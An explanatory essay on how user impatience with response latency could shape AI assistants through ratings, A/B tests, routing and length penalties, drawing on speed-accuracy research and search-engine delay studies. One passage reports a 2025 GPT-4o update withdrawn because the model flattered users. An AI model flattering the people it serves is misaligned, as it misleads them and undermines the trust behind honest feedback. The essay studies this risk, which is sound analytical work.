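# Latency as a hidden training signal in deployed AI assistants

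## What latency is and how it could shape a model

Latency is the time a user waits for a computer system to answer. With AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the wait can last from two seconds to several minutes. During most of a long wait, the model is usually generating text to work through the problem before it starts on the answer. Users react to both the wait and the answer when they rate a response, retry, leave, or come back the next day, and companies use records of those reactions to choose and train models. Latency could therefore change how an assistant answers, even if nobody at the company decided that it should be fast.

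Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into an assistant and asks whether the landlord may keep her deposit. One version of the assistant starts answering after 5 seconds and gives a clear, plausible answer that misses an exception on page nine. Another takes 30 seconds and catches the exception. The tenant sees only one of these answers. If she gets the quick one, she may well give it a thumbs-up and leave happy. If she gets the slow one, she may have opened another tab by the time it arrives, and she may rate it lower, not rate it at all, or try a competitor next time. The long wait may also impress her. She would notice an extra 25 seconds at once, but if she got the quick answer, she would learn about the exception only when the landlord kept the deposit, weeks after she rated it.

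Those two versions can differ in just one setting, reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with a newer version, has five levels of reasoning effort. The figures below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

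| Reasoning effort | Seconds before the answer begins | Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 | 43 |
| Medium (default) | 5.91 | 52 |
| High | 36.70 | 55 |
| Xhigh | 96.50 | 55 |
| Max | 200.35 | 57 |

Going from medium to high adds about 31 seconds to the wait and three points to the score. Artificial Analysis measures waits and scores on different tasks, so the table doesn't show how much longer a better answer to any particular question takes. But the 5-second assistant and the 30-second assistant can be the same model.

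### Where the seconds go

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A request first crosses the network and queues until hardware is free. The model then reads the prompt, along with the earlier conversation and any attached documents. This step is quick because the model can process all of those tokens in parallel. Epoch AI, a research group, timed four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with reasoning switched off. It estimated that adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt takes between 0.07 and 0.22 seconds longer. Its estimates also include a fixed delay of between about 0.5 and 1.8 seconds, depending on the model, regardless of prompt length.

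Next, the model generates reasoning tokens, the text in which it works on the problem before answering. Companies also call this thinking. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the number of reasoning tokens ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. The model produces them one at a time, so each adds to the wait. It may also pause to call a tool, for example to search the web or run code, then wait for the result, read it and reason some more. Finally, it writes the answer, again one token at a time.

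Microsoft gives its cloud customers a formula for the total: the time to first token, plus the time per token multiplied by the number of tokens generated. For a reasoning model without tools it helps to count the reasoning and the answer separately:

wait for the first word = overhead + (reasoning tokens ÷ speed)

wait for the last word = wait for the first word + (answer tokens ÷ speed)

Suppose the overhead (network, queue and reading the prompt) is 1 second and the model generates 50 tokens a second, close to the 45 to 49 that Artificial Analysis lists for GPT-6 Astra. If the model generates 1,500 reasoning tokens, they take 30 seconds, so the tenant sees the first word after 31 seconds. A 300-token answer takes another 6 seconds and ends at 37. If the same model generates only 200 reasoning tokens, with the same queue, prompt and hardware, the answer starts at 5 seconds and ends at 11.

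This is why most advice on speeding up a model is about making it write less. OpenAI's developer guide *Latency optimization* estimates that halving the output may cut the wait by about half, while halving the prompt may save 1 to 5 percent. A model that is faster per token doesn't necessarily finish sooner. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) compared two open models on mathematics problems and found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B was quicker per token than Qwen2.5-72B but took longer overall because it wrote many more tokens.

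Time to first token is the time from sending a prompt to seeing the first piece of the answer. Some benchmarks instead measure the time to the first reasoning token, which the user often can't read. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore separately measures time to first answer token, which includes the reasoning and is closer to the user's actual wait. In a chat, this is most of the wait that matters, because assistants show their text as they write it, and 50 tokens a second is more than 2,000 words a minute, far faster than people read. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to waiting by varying the time to first token while keeping the writing speed fixed. They used delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds, and chose 20 as a realistic figure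 for reasoning models.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools, differ in that nobody reads their turns until they are complete, as *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, points out. The whole turn is therefore waiting time. In the eight customer-service episodes that paper examined, reasoning made up 86 percent of the tokens the agent wrote. *SPORK* (2026) attributed 16 percent of an agent's time to waiting for tools on tasks with company databases, and 37 percent on a demanding web-browsing test. *JS$^2$* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents' requests, found that queueing can become the largest part of the model's response time on a busy system.

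A user can't tell whether a delay comes from a long queue or from the model's reasoning, but training can change only some causes of delay. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The weights affect how many reasoning tokens the model generates, how often it calls tools and how long its answers are, but they don't affect how long a request waits in a queue or how fast an outside website responds. If users' impatience gets into training, it will show up in the model's reasoning, tool use and answer length.

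### Training on feedback and testing on users

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. Some rewards come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program runs. Others come from people, but people can't read every response in a long training run, so companies often train a second model, a reward model, on human judgments to predict how good an answer is. Its training data are typically pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, and it learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The reward is a single number that doesn't show why the response earned it. If a response with 200 reasoning tokens scores 0.8 and one with 1,500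 scores 0.6, the update favours everything about the shorter response, including its brief reasoning, whether that response scored well because it was clearer or because people had marked down similar answers that kept them waiting.

An A/B test gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between large groups probably comes from the versions and not from the people. Once a candidate model has passed its other checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns before deciding whether to release it. These results can outweigh other doubts. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update that test users seemed to like, although some of its expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off.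 It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered people. A test of whole models also doesn't separate the effect of latency from the effects of other changes. If a candidate writes better answers but takes 20 seconds longer, the test shows which version users preferred overall, but not how much the delay affected their preference.

### Four routes from the wait to the assistant

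Latency can shape a model most directly through user feedback used as a reward. The tenant's thumbs-down on a slow answer goes into a dataset that shapes the reward, and reinforcement learning then changes the assistant's weights. OpenAI used this kind of data in its April 2025 update, which added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For latency to affect the model this way, users have to mark down slow answers, and some feature of those answers, such as their length, has to correlate with the wait, because a reward model normally scores the text, not the response time.

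A company can also select among finished models by A/B test. If the candidate that reasons less wins, users get a model with different weights, even though the test didn't change the weights of either candidate. One such choice might have little effect, but OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, and often built each from many small training adjustments that it had tested separately. If each round starts from the last winner, a mild preference for speed could add up, as small selections do in animal breeding.

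Defaults and routing change a model's settings but not its weights. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in March 2026 the company lowered the default effort level that Claude Code, its coding assistant, sends to the model, because long waits were making the program look frozen, and it reversed the decision in April. This setting alone can have a large effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many tokens at its highest effort level as at its lowest on the same tests. A router decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers a request. A company may train the router on users' reactions, which changes the router's weights but not those of the models behind it. Settings are also easy to undo, and some products let users do so themselves.

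Finally, a company can explicitly penalize length by lowering the reward as the model uses more tokens or steps. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus 0.0001 for every reasoning token. Then 1,500 tokens lower the reward by 0.15 and 200 lower it by 0.02, so the longer reasoning earns a higher expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 13 percentage points. Training on this reward changes the weights, so it can change how much the model thinks even when the effort setting stays the same.

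### Hidden and declared pressure

Latency is a hidden training signal when the wait for a response affects the feedback even though nobody chose speed as a goal. For example, a team that trains on thumbs-up ratings may sincerely believe it is training for helpfulness while also rewarding speed to some extent.

A length penalty is a declared choice. In the example above, an engineer picked 0.0001, and the company can defend that number, publish it or set it to zero. Lowering a default because users complained about waiting is also a declared choice, as is running an A/B test with latency as a guardrail metric, a measure that a product change must not worsen. Hidden pressure has no such number to adjust, and the people responsible may not know it is there. It also doesn't have to change the model's weights. A router trained on ratings could send too many questions to the fast model even though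 nobody asked for that.

Rewarding speed is arguably reasonable, because users' time is worth something. Wanting a fast answer to a simple question is a perfectly good preference, and a company that ignored it would serve its users badly. The tenant's case is harder because she can't see what she lost by getting a faster answer. Her rating is a good guide to the tradeoff only if she can judge both speed and quality, and when she rates the answer she can judge only its speed. Ratings might also favour slower assistants, if people take a pause as a sign of care.

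The effects of cost are easy to mistake for the effects of latency. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million, the 1,500 tokens in the example cost 7.5 cents, while 200 would cost 1 cent. Companies that charge a flat subscription therefore have a reason to shorten reasoning even if their users don't mind waiting. So the fact that a model reasons less than its predecessor isn't, by itself, evidence that latency played a part.

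### What might go wrong

Latency may push assistants toward shorter reasoning, shallower answers and overconfidence. Each of these effects could occur without the others, though people tend to treat them as one.

Shorter reasoning is the easiest effect to check, by counting the reasoning tokens a model uses on the same questions before and after a change. A lower count may be harmless, since a model can cut repetition and still reach the same answer.

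A shallow answer leaves out considerations or checks that the question called for, such as an exception on page nine of a lease. Token counts can't show whether answers have become shallower, because a short answer may be complete and a long one padded, so someone has to grade the content. The speed-accuracy tradeoff, in which deciding faster with the same ability means more errors, is a general reason to expect that pressure for speed will lead to worse answers at some point. That point has to be measured for each model and task.

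An assistant is overconfident when it claims more certainty than its record of being right supports. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, measures this. An assistant that is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 90 percent sure is overconfident, however long it takes to answer. A model that reasons briefly and admits it is unsure may be better calibrated than one that reasons for a minute and insists it is right. Ratings could also make a model overconfident even if latency had no effect, because people like a firm answer. To show that latency is the cause, researchers would have to collect feedback on the same answers delivered at different speeds, train a model on each set, and compare the models' calibration.

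## The tradeoff between speed and accuracy

People who hurry a decision make more mistakes. Psychologists have measured this since at least 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*). Researchers have since found the same tradeoff in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. An assistant that reasons before it answers also takes time to decide, so this research offers a first guess at how pressure for speed would affect it. The research also includes a simple mathematical model of when hurrying is sensible and how it affects confidence.

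Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, had twenty psychology students in Basel watch clouds of moving dots and press a button to say whether the cloud was drifting left or right. On easy trials 20 percent of the dots moved together, on hard trials 10 percent did, and the rest moved at random. In some blocks the experimenters stressed accuracy and flagged every error. In others they stressed speed, showed "too slow" after any response slower than 0.8 seconds, and never told the students whether they were right. On easy trials, hurrying cut the average response time from 0.63 to 0.49 seconds and accuracy from 95 to 85 percent. On hard trials, it cut the average response time from 0.75 to 0.52 seconds and accuracy from 86 to 75 percent.

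The feedback in the speed blocks, like the rating the tenant would give after her lease question, penalizes slowness and contains no information about errors.

The tradeoff appears reliably when people are made to hurry. When they set their own pace, small changes in speed have no consistent relationship with accuracy, as Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues found in *Speed accuracy tradeoff?* (2020). One likely reason is that people answer quickly when they find a question easy. Comparing an AI model's long responses with its short ones has the same problem. Harder questions tend to get both more reasoning and more wrong answers, so reasoning can look harmful even where it helps. A fair test varies the thinking time on the same questions.

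### How evidence becomes a decision

The standard explanation of the tradeoff is the drift-diffusion model, which Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) analyse in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*. Picture a running tally of evidence between two possible answers. It starts at zero, halfway between a threshold at +z for the right answer and one at −z for the wrong answer. At every moment two things move it:

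change in tally = A × (a small step of time) + random noise of strength c

The drift, A, is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the right answer. It is higher when more of the dots move together. Noise pushes the tally up or down at random. When the tally reaches either threshold, the decider stops and gives the corresponding answer. Errors happen when noise pushes the tally to the wrong threshold before the drift can bring it to the right one.

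Two formulas give the results, averaged over many decisions:

error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Raising the threshold z therefore lowers the error rate and lengthens the decision. With A and c both set to 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives 27 percent errors in 0.23 units of time, a threshold of 1 gives 12 percent in 0.76, and a threshold of 1.5 gives 5 percent in 1.36. Going from 0.5 to 1 cuts the error rate by 15 percentage points, while going from 1 to 1.5 cuts it by only 7, though both steps add about the same amount of time.

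The returns diminish even though evidence comes in at a steady rate. Each extra half-unit multiplies the odds of being right by about 2.7, so they go from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1 to 20:1. But once an answer is probably right, better odds add little to the probability that it is right. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, found much the same pattern in people. Over a wide variety of tasks, the log odds of a correct response rose linearly with reaction time.

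For a choice between two options with a fixed drift and noise level, one procedure reaches a given error rate in the shortest average time. A decider that already uses this procedure can get faster only by accepting more errors or finding better evidence per second.

The model also separates ability (the drift relative to the noise) from caution (the threshold). Heitz, drawing on work that includes a 1977 paper by Wayne Wickelgren, warns that measuring each group at only one speed confuses the two. Anyone trying to detect the effects of latency on an assistant faces the same problem, because a new version that is faster and less accurate than the old one may have the same ability and stop sooner, or it may be a weaker model. Running both versions at several levels of reasoning effort would help distinguish these possibilities.

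In people, the threshold and the drift aren't completely separate. *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* (2014) found that instructions to be accurate raised the threshold throughout training and also the drift at the start. Hurrying may therefore reduce the quality of the evidence, at least for beginners, as well as the time spent collecting it.

### What a second is worth

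An accurate decision is no use if it comes too late, as Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off*. Suppose a decision is worth its accuracy minus w times the time it takes, where w is the weight given to time. The table applies three values of w to the thresholds above.

| Threshold | Errors | Mean time | Value at w = 0.1 | Value at w = 0.2 | Value at w = 0.3 |
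|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 1.36 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The best of the three thresholds shifts from the most careful to the least careful as the penalty on time, w, increases. Bogacz and colleagues show that if any threshold is allowed, exactly one is best for each value of w. Solving their equation for this example gives a threshold of about 1.34 at w = 0.1 and 0.70 at w = 0.3. The error rate rises from 6 percent to 20 percent, even though both deciders think for the best length of time given their penalty.

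A company that gives up some accuracy to make its assistant faster hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The mistake, if there is one, is penalizing delay by the wrong amount for the user or the task. Suppose a tenant asks about her lease because she wants her $1,500 deposit back, and she values her time at $30 an hour. Waiting an extra 25 seconds costs her 21 cents, so it is worthwhile if it raises her chance of recovering the deposit by more than about one in 7,000. If she wanted a synonym instead, and avoiding a poor one were worth 10 cents to her, the wait wouldn't be worthwhile even if it guaranteed a good one. Feedback pooled from all users would probably produce something like an average penalty for delay. If most conversations are closer to the synonym request, that penalty will be much too high for the lease question.

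The right amount of thinking also depends on difficulty, even when the penalty on time stays the same. At w = 0.1 and with the noise unchanged, the best threshold for very clear evidence (A = 3) leads to a decision in 0.28 units of time, with fewer than 1 percent errors. For the moderately clear evidence in the example (A = 1), the decision takes 1.17 units. For evidence that barely rises above the noise (A = 0.1), it takes only 0.06 units, with 49 percent errors, which is barely better than guessing. A good decider is quick on both easy and hopeless questions and spends its time on those in between, where thinking changes the answer. A constant penalty on time is therefore quite different from an instruction to think less about everything, but to respond well to it, the decider needs some idea of how hard the question is.

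People often err on the side of accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues discuss experiments by Maddox and Bohil in which participants leaned towards accuracy even when told to earn as much as possible. One explanation Maddox and Bohil offered was that feedback about errors in such experiments is often at least as noticeable as feedback about earnings. Users of an assistant notice waits more readily than errors, so if this explanation is right, their feedback should lean towards speed.

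Increasing the penalty for time doesn't always make answers gradually faster and less accurate. Swensson (1968), in *The Elusive Tradeoff*, charged people for every moment they took to tell two shapes apart, and varied how much more a right answer paid than a wrong one. In the first three experiments, eleven of the twelve participants never settled for moderate speed with moderate accuracy. They either answered carefully, with 5 percent errors or fewer, or stopped looking and pressed a button they had chosen in advance, with 50 percent errors. Swensson suspected this was because people had to look for a while, and be charged for it, before looking helped at all. When he stopped charging for the first 250 milliseconds, all three people he tested traded speed for accuracy smoothly, though none of them had done so before. Reasoning may also take some time before it starts to help. If so, a slightly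 larger time penalty could switch a router from careful answers to quick ones on a whole class of questions.

### Why haste isn't overconfidence

In the worked example, a decider that stops at a threshold of 0.5 is right 73 percent of the time, and one that stops at 1.5 is right 95 percent of the time. If each has access to its own threshold and to how clear the evidence is, it can report its exact accuracy as its confidence. Both are then perfectly calibrated, although the one with the lower threshold makes more than five times as many errors. It would be overconfident if it stopped at 0.5 but reported 95 percent confidence.

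That requires a second failure, in how the decider reports its certainty. This could happen in an assistant if, for example, raters reward firm wording, or a company shortens the reasoning of a model that learned its confident phrasing when it reasoned for longer.

People seem to lower their confidence when they hurry. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022) had 32 people judge moving dots and then rate their confidence on a six-point scale. When the instructions stressed speed, responses took 650 milliseconds instead of 832, accuracy fell from 78.8 to 76.2 percent, and average confidence fell from 4.65 to 4.55. Because the scale didn't use percentages, the result can't show whether confidence fell enough to match the drop in accuracy.

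Desender and colleagues explain confidence by evidence that keeps building up after a choice. Someone who hastily presses the wrong button, for example, often realizes it a moment later. An assistant can catch its errors this way only if it keeps checking after it has settled on an answer, and checking is probably among the first things that a tighter reasoning budget cuts. Less reasoning could lead to overconfidence in this way, but this is a conjecture that researchers would have to test by measuring assistants' calibration directly.

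Thinking for longer can increase overconfidence even as it improves accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues also consider a version of the model in which the drift varies between decisions and is sometimes negative, so that the evidence tends to point to the wrong answer. Suppose the drift is 1 on 80 percent of questions and −1 on the rest, but the decider assumes it is always 1. With a stopping threshold of 0.5, its confidence is 73 percent and its accuracy is 64 percent. With a threshold of 1.5, its confidence is 95 percent and its accuracy is 77 percent, so its overconfidence doubles from 9 points to 18.

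### Do reasoning models make the same tradeoff?

Reasoning tokens correspond roughly to the accumulating evidence in the drift-diffusion model, and the effort setting to the threshold. GPT-6 Astra's scores in the previous section follow about the curve that the drift-diffusion model predicts, with most of the gain in the first few extra seconds and a nearly flat stretch after that. These scores are averages over many kinds of task, so the flat stretch could hide gains on some questions and losses on others.

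Other reasoning models also stop gaining accuracy from longer reasoning at some point. In *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhu and Li (2025) survey research on "overthinking", which means producing long and repetitive reasoning even for trivial questions. They conclude that extremely long reasoning doesn't consistently improve accuracy, and that the best length differs from task to task. One study they describe found that a model's first solution is already correct in most cases, and that the alternatives and re-checks after it add very little accuracy. For example, if a model reaches the right answer after 400 tokens but writes 1,500, nearly three-quarters of its reasoning doesn't improve the answer.

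Stopping at 400 would still have been risky, because the model had no answer key, and when its first solution was wrong, only further checking could have corrected it. Most of this research also uses mathematics and programming problems, often with small open models from 2025. Problems with one checkable answer are a poor guide to work on a lease, where the danger is leaving something out.

In the simple drift-diffusion model, more time always improves accuracy if the drift is positive, but reduces it if the drift is negative. With A = −1, the three thresholds give error rates of 73, 88 and 95 percent, so a decider who has misread the question gets worse by thinking longer. Bogacz and colleagues also analyse a variant in which an early lead reinforces itself, and there some errors remain however long the decision takes. A language model that builds on its own first mistaken step might behave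 in either way, though nobody has derived these formulas from how language models work.

Some researchers score efficiency with a formula that penalizes long reasoning, and the penalty can be surprisingly large. One measure in Zhu and Li's survey divides the square of accuracy by the average length of the reasoning. Accuracy is squared to give it more weight, yet a model that is right 80 percent of the time with 1,500 tokens still scores slightly lower than one that is right 57 percent of the time with 750, even though few users would choose the second model for a question they cared about.

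Models that are asked to hurry often run late instead of trading accuracy for speed as people do. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five existing models a timer and three-quarters of their usual reasoning time, and counted late answers as wrong. The questions covered competition mathematics, general mathematics and graduate-level science. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, the model missed the deadline on more than half of the questions. GPT-5.1 finished 48 percent of the science questions in time and got 44 percent right, so it lost far more to lateness than to hasty mistakes, though the questions it finished were probably the easier ones. It checked the timer on only 8 percent of the science questions. But DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every competition problem and still missed two-thirds of the deadlines.

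The students in Basel lowered their thresholds when the experimenters asked them to, but these models mostly kept reasoning. Zhu and Li similarly report that models trained by reinforcement learning often reason even when instructed to go straight to the answer, whereas models trained on worked examples follow the instruction. Asking for a quick answer may therefore have little effect, while training can have more. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer within a time limit. Late answers received no reward, and correct answers given in time received a bonus that grew with the share of the time used. The model finished 52 percent of the science questions in time and got 36 percent right, compared with 36 and 20 percent for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size. Some of the improvement may come from its earlier training on a million examples written by a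 larger model. Unlike a length penalty, the reward encouraged the model to use the available time.

For agents, time pressure affects which model is best as well as how long it should think. Ma and colleagues had models of different sizes play text adventure games under time limits. When the game responded instantly, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion versions on one game with limits between 50 and 120 seconds, because it could make more moves. When the game took about 50 seconds to respond, all the models made a similar number of moves and the largest won consistently. The smallest models did badly however fast the game responded. A company that switched to a smaller model to save its users time would lose little on tasks like the game with instant responses, but on tasks with slow responses it would give up accuracy and save hardly any time.

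## What delay experiments in search and recommendation found

Search companies had to trade speed against quality long before developers of AI assistants did, and they could test the tradeoff on millions of people. In the cleanest tests, engineers delayed the results page for a random group of users without changing the results, so any difference from the control group came from the wait. Waiting can influence a model through records of people's behaviour only if the wait itself changes that behaviour.

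### Slowing down Google and Bing

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes tests in which Google's servers paused for 50 to 400 milliseconds before or while sending the results page.

| When the server paused | Length of pause | Length of test | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending anything | 50 ms | 4 weeks | No effect found |
| Before sending anything | 100 ms | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
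| After the page header | 200 ms | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| After the page header | 400 ms | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| After the ads, before the remaining results | 200 ms | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

These losses are tiny for any one person. Even with the largest loss, someone who normally searches four times a day would skip only about one search every six weeks. But the losses grew with exposure. Among people who were in the test from the start, the 400 ms delay cut searches by 0.44 percent in the first three weeks and by about 0.75 percent in the next three. After Google removed the delay, the same people still searched 0.21 percent less than the control group over the following five weeks. A test of only a week or two would have missed much of this.

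Brutlag treats the number of searches as a sign of satisfaction, which is reasonable when both groups get the same results. If the results differed, the number of searches would be a worse measure, because someone who finds the answer on the first attempt also searches less.

Bing tested longer delays, of up to 2 seconds. The 2-second delay cut queries per user by 1.8 percent and revenue per user by 4.3 percent, according to Perspectives' *The Cost of Latency*. A 1-second delay cut revenue by 2.8 percent, according to WPO Stats' *Performance studies related to "2009"*, so the additional second reduced revenue by less than the first. The 1-second delay also postponed the user's first click by 1.9 seconds, nearly twice the delay, as Stubbornella reported in *The Year of Business Metrics*. Bing's explanation was that people get distracted while they wait and take time to refocus.

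Other companies reported bigger effects. Souders (2010), in *WPO*, lists a Yahoo test in which a 400 ms slowdown cut "full-page traffic" by 5 to 9 percent. Yahoo measured page traffic, not searches, so its result isn't directly comparable with Google's 0.59 percent for the same delay.

Bing later ran a more careful test, which Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*. For two weeks it slowed the server by 100 ms for a tenth of its users and by 250 ms for another tenth. They estimated from the results that every 100 ms of extra speed would raise revenue by 0.6 percent. An engineer who made the server 10 ms faster would more than cover their own employment cost for a year. By 2017, a 100 ms speedup was worth $18 million a year to Bing, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) in *Speed Matters*.

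The effect of a delay also depends on which part of the page is late. When Bing delayed some material in the right-hand column by 250 ms, Kohavi and colleagues detected no effect on its main metrics, even with almost 20 million users in the experiment. People seem to mind waiting for the content they came for. In an assistant, the closest equivalent to that wait is the time to the first word of the answer.

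### What a guardrail does to a good idea

Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend using latency as a guardrail metric, which a product change must not worsen. Such a rule can be strict. Most of Bing's experiments fail, and Kohavi and colleagues say that the successful ones typically improve its main metrics by only 0.1 to 1 percent. A new ranking method might give better results, worth 0.5 percent of revenue, but take an extra 100 ms. That delay costs 0.6 percent of revenue, so the test would show a small loss even though the ranking is better.

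That decision is fine if revenue captures what the better results are worth to users, but it may capture only part of that value. A company can measure the effect of a delay precisely because every user experiences it, whereas the benefit of better results may go to a few people with difficult questions and may not appear in any metric. In *Speed Matters*, his 2009 blog post about the Google tests, Brutlag urged site designers to think twice before adding a feature that slows a site if the feature's benefit is unproven. This is sensible advice for a decorative widget, but applied to everything, it would require improvements in quality to be proven before they could justify a delay.

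Kohavi and colleagues suggest that a company can also use its delay experiments to avoid rejecting a good feature because it is slow. If the company knows how much 100 ms of delay worsens a test result, it can adjust the feature's result for its delay, estimate how the feature would do if it were fast, and decide whether to invest in speeding it up. Adding delay at random could also help to correct feedback on assistants by separating the effect of delay from that of content.

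### What people notice and what they do

People can react to a delay they don't notice. In *A Controlled User Study on Human Perception of Web Search Latency* (Arapakis, Bai and Cambazoglu, 2014), 12 people searched for well-known websites and said after each search whether the response had felt slow or normal. They did no better than chance when the added delay was below 500 ms, and almost always noticed when it was above 1,000 ms. The delays that made Google's users search less were all in the range these 12 people couldn't reliably detect.

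Users' sensitivity to delay depended on the speed they were used to. They noticed an added delay of 750 ms about 82 percent of the time on Google, which was normally fast, but no more often than chance on Yahoo, which was slower and more erratic. A company that speeds up its product may therefore make its users more likely to notice later delays.

A delay can have no detectable effect on users' ratings. In spring 2007, Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone had forty adults try two mock search engines that differed only in colour and speed (*User Preference and Search Engine Latency*). The fast one took a quarter of a second, and the slow one took 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds, depending on the participant. After each block of ten searches, people rated their satisfaction with each engine and said which they preferred. The most common answer was no preference, and the researchers found no reliable link between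 these ratings and the delay. The ratings did depend on which searches people had made with each engine.

At the end, participants could choose either engine for each of ten more searches. The researchers estimated that someone with no colour preference would choose the fast engine 66 percent of the time if the slow one took 4 seconds, and 81 percent of the time if it took 5. Only eight people tested each delay. The 4-second result disappears if any one of three particular participants is left out, but the 5-second result is more robust.

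If users of AI assistants behave like this, latency will affect thumbs-up ratings less than it affects what people do, such as whether they return. Latency would then be more likely to shape assistants through selection by A/B test than through training on ratings. A study of forty people using a mock search engine is limited evidence for this, but it is a reason not to dismiss latency just because a company's satisfaction scores look flat.

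People can be far more patient when the task is harder or the device is slower. In *Impact of Response Latency on User Behaviour in Mobile Web Search*, Arapakis, Park and Pielot (2021) gave 30 people research tasks on their phones, such as working out how to build a soapbox racing car, with delays of 0.3 to 13 seconds. Ratings fell significantly only at the longest delays, and the researchers estimated that people tolerate delays of up to about 7 to 10 seconds. Warning half of the participants to expect a bad connection made no significant difference.

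### Which searches can wait

In *Slow Search* (2013), Teevan, Collins-Thompson and colleagues looked at whether delay matters more for some searches than for others. Using a week of Bing's logs, they compared people's behaviour after the same query when the page loaded quickly and when it loaded slowly. The fastest group of page loads took 0.5 to 0.7 seconds and the slowest took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds. They included 4,731 queries, each with at least 100 page loads in every speed group.

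Navigational queries, such as "facebook", are attempts to reach a particular site. For these, abandonment was 29 percent higher in the slowest group than in the fastest. For informational queries, such as "state abbreviations", it was 16 percent higher. These increases are relative, so a 29 percent rise would take an abandonment rate of 10 percent to about 13 percent. People who clicked took 33 percent longer on navigational queries and 25 percent longer on informational ones. The rise in abandonment tapered off, with no significant difference between the two slowest groups for either kind of query.

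Comparing slow and fast results for the same query controls for the possibility that difficult queries are both slower and less satisfying. But these delays weren't randomly assigned. People with poor connections get more slow pages and may also click less for other reasons, which could explain part of the effect. Abandonment isn't always a failure, since someone who wants a state's abbreviation may read it on the results page and leave.

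Speed can also distort click data. In 2013, Bing moved to a faster delivery network and several teams saw abandonment fall. Kohavi and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement came from recording clicks more reliably. Some browsers had been dropping click reports when users left the page. A company that trusts its click data could therefore overestimate how much users like a faster version.

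Teevan and colleagues also asked people how long they would wait for something better. They surveyed 141 Microsoft employees about their most recent search that had needed more than one query. The median respondent had spent 10 minutes on it. The median respondent would wait 5 minutes for the engine to find the best possible answer while they did something else, or 1 minute for an acceptable one. In a second survey, of 1,335 people online, respondents were also most willing to wait for a perfect answer and least willing to wait for a slightly better one.

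People said they would accept waits hundreds of times longer than the delays that reduced Google searches if waiting got them better results, but their answers suggest that some doubted it would. Respondents had spent a median of 15 minutes on very important searches and 5 on less important ones, yet they would wait only 3 minutes for the engine to handle an important search, compared with 5 for a less important one. Two-fifths of respondents mentioned trust, saying they would wait longer if they knew the results would be what they needed. Those whose own search had gone badly would wait 10 minutes, compared with 2.5 for those who had found the best possible results.

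The tenant with the lease has an important question, but she has no particular reason to believe that another 25 seconds will improve the answer. Since the quick answer looks fine, she won't think her search has gone badly.

### A search engine that took its time

Surveys about hypothetical search engines may not predict what people do with a real one. In *User Behavior in Asynchronous Slow Search*, Burton and Collins-Thompson (2016) added a "Work Harder" button to an ordinary search page and tested it with 44 people, mostly students. Pressing the button started a five-minute background search, during which people could keep searching themselves. The tasks had several conditions to satisfy, such as naming five video games that featured Pharrell Williams's music.

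The researchers simulated the improvement by choosing good documents in advance and having the server insert them into the results. For one group of 13, these documents gradually rose to the top over the five minutes. For another group of 15, they appeared in the middle of the list and stayed there. The remaining 16 had no button.

People in the group with rising results learned to wait. In their first task, they started 0.62 slow searches on average and cancelled 0.23 of them. In their second, they started one each and cancelled only 0.08. Users also felt that the slow search made the tasks easier, but their answers were no better. With rising results, 72 percent of the items they gave were correct, compared with 83 percent for people with no button and 85 percent for the group whose good documents stayed in place. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups were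 so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

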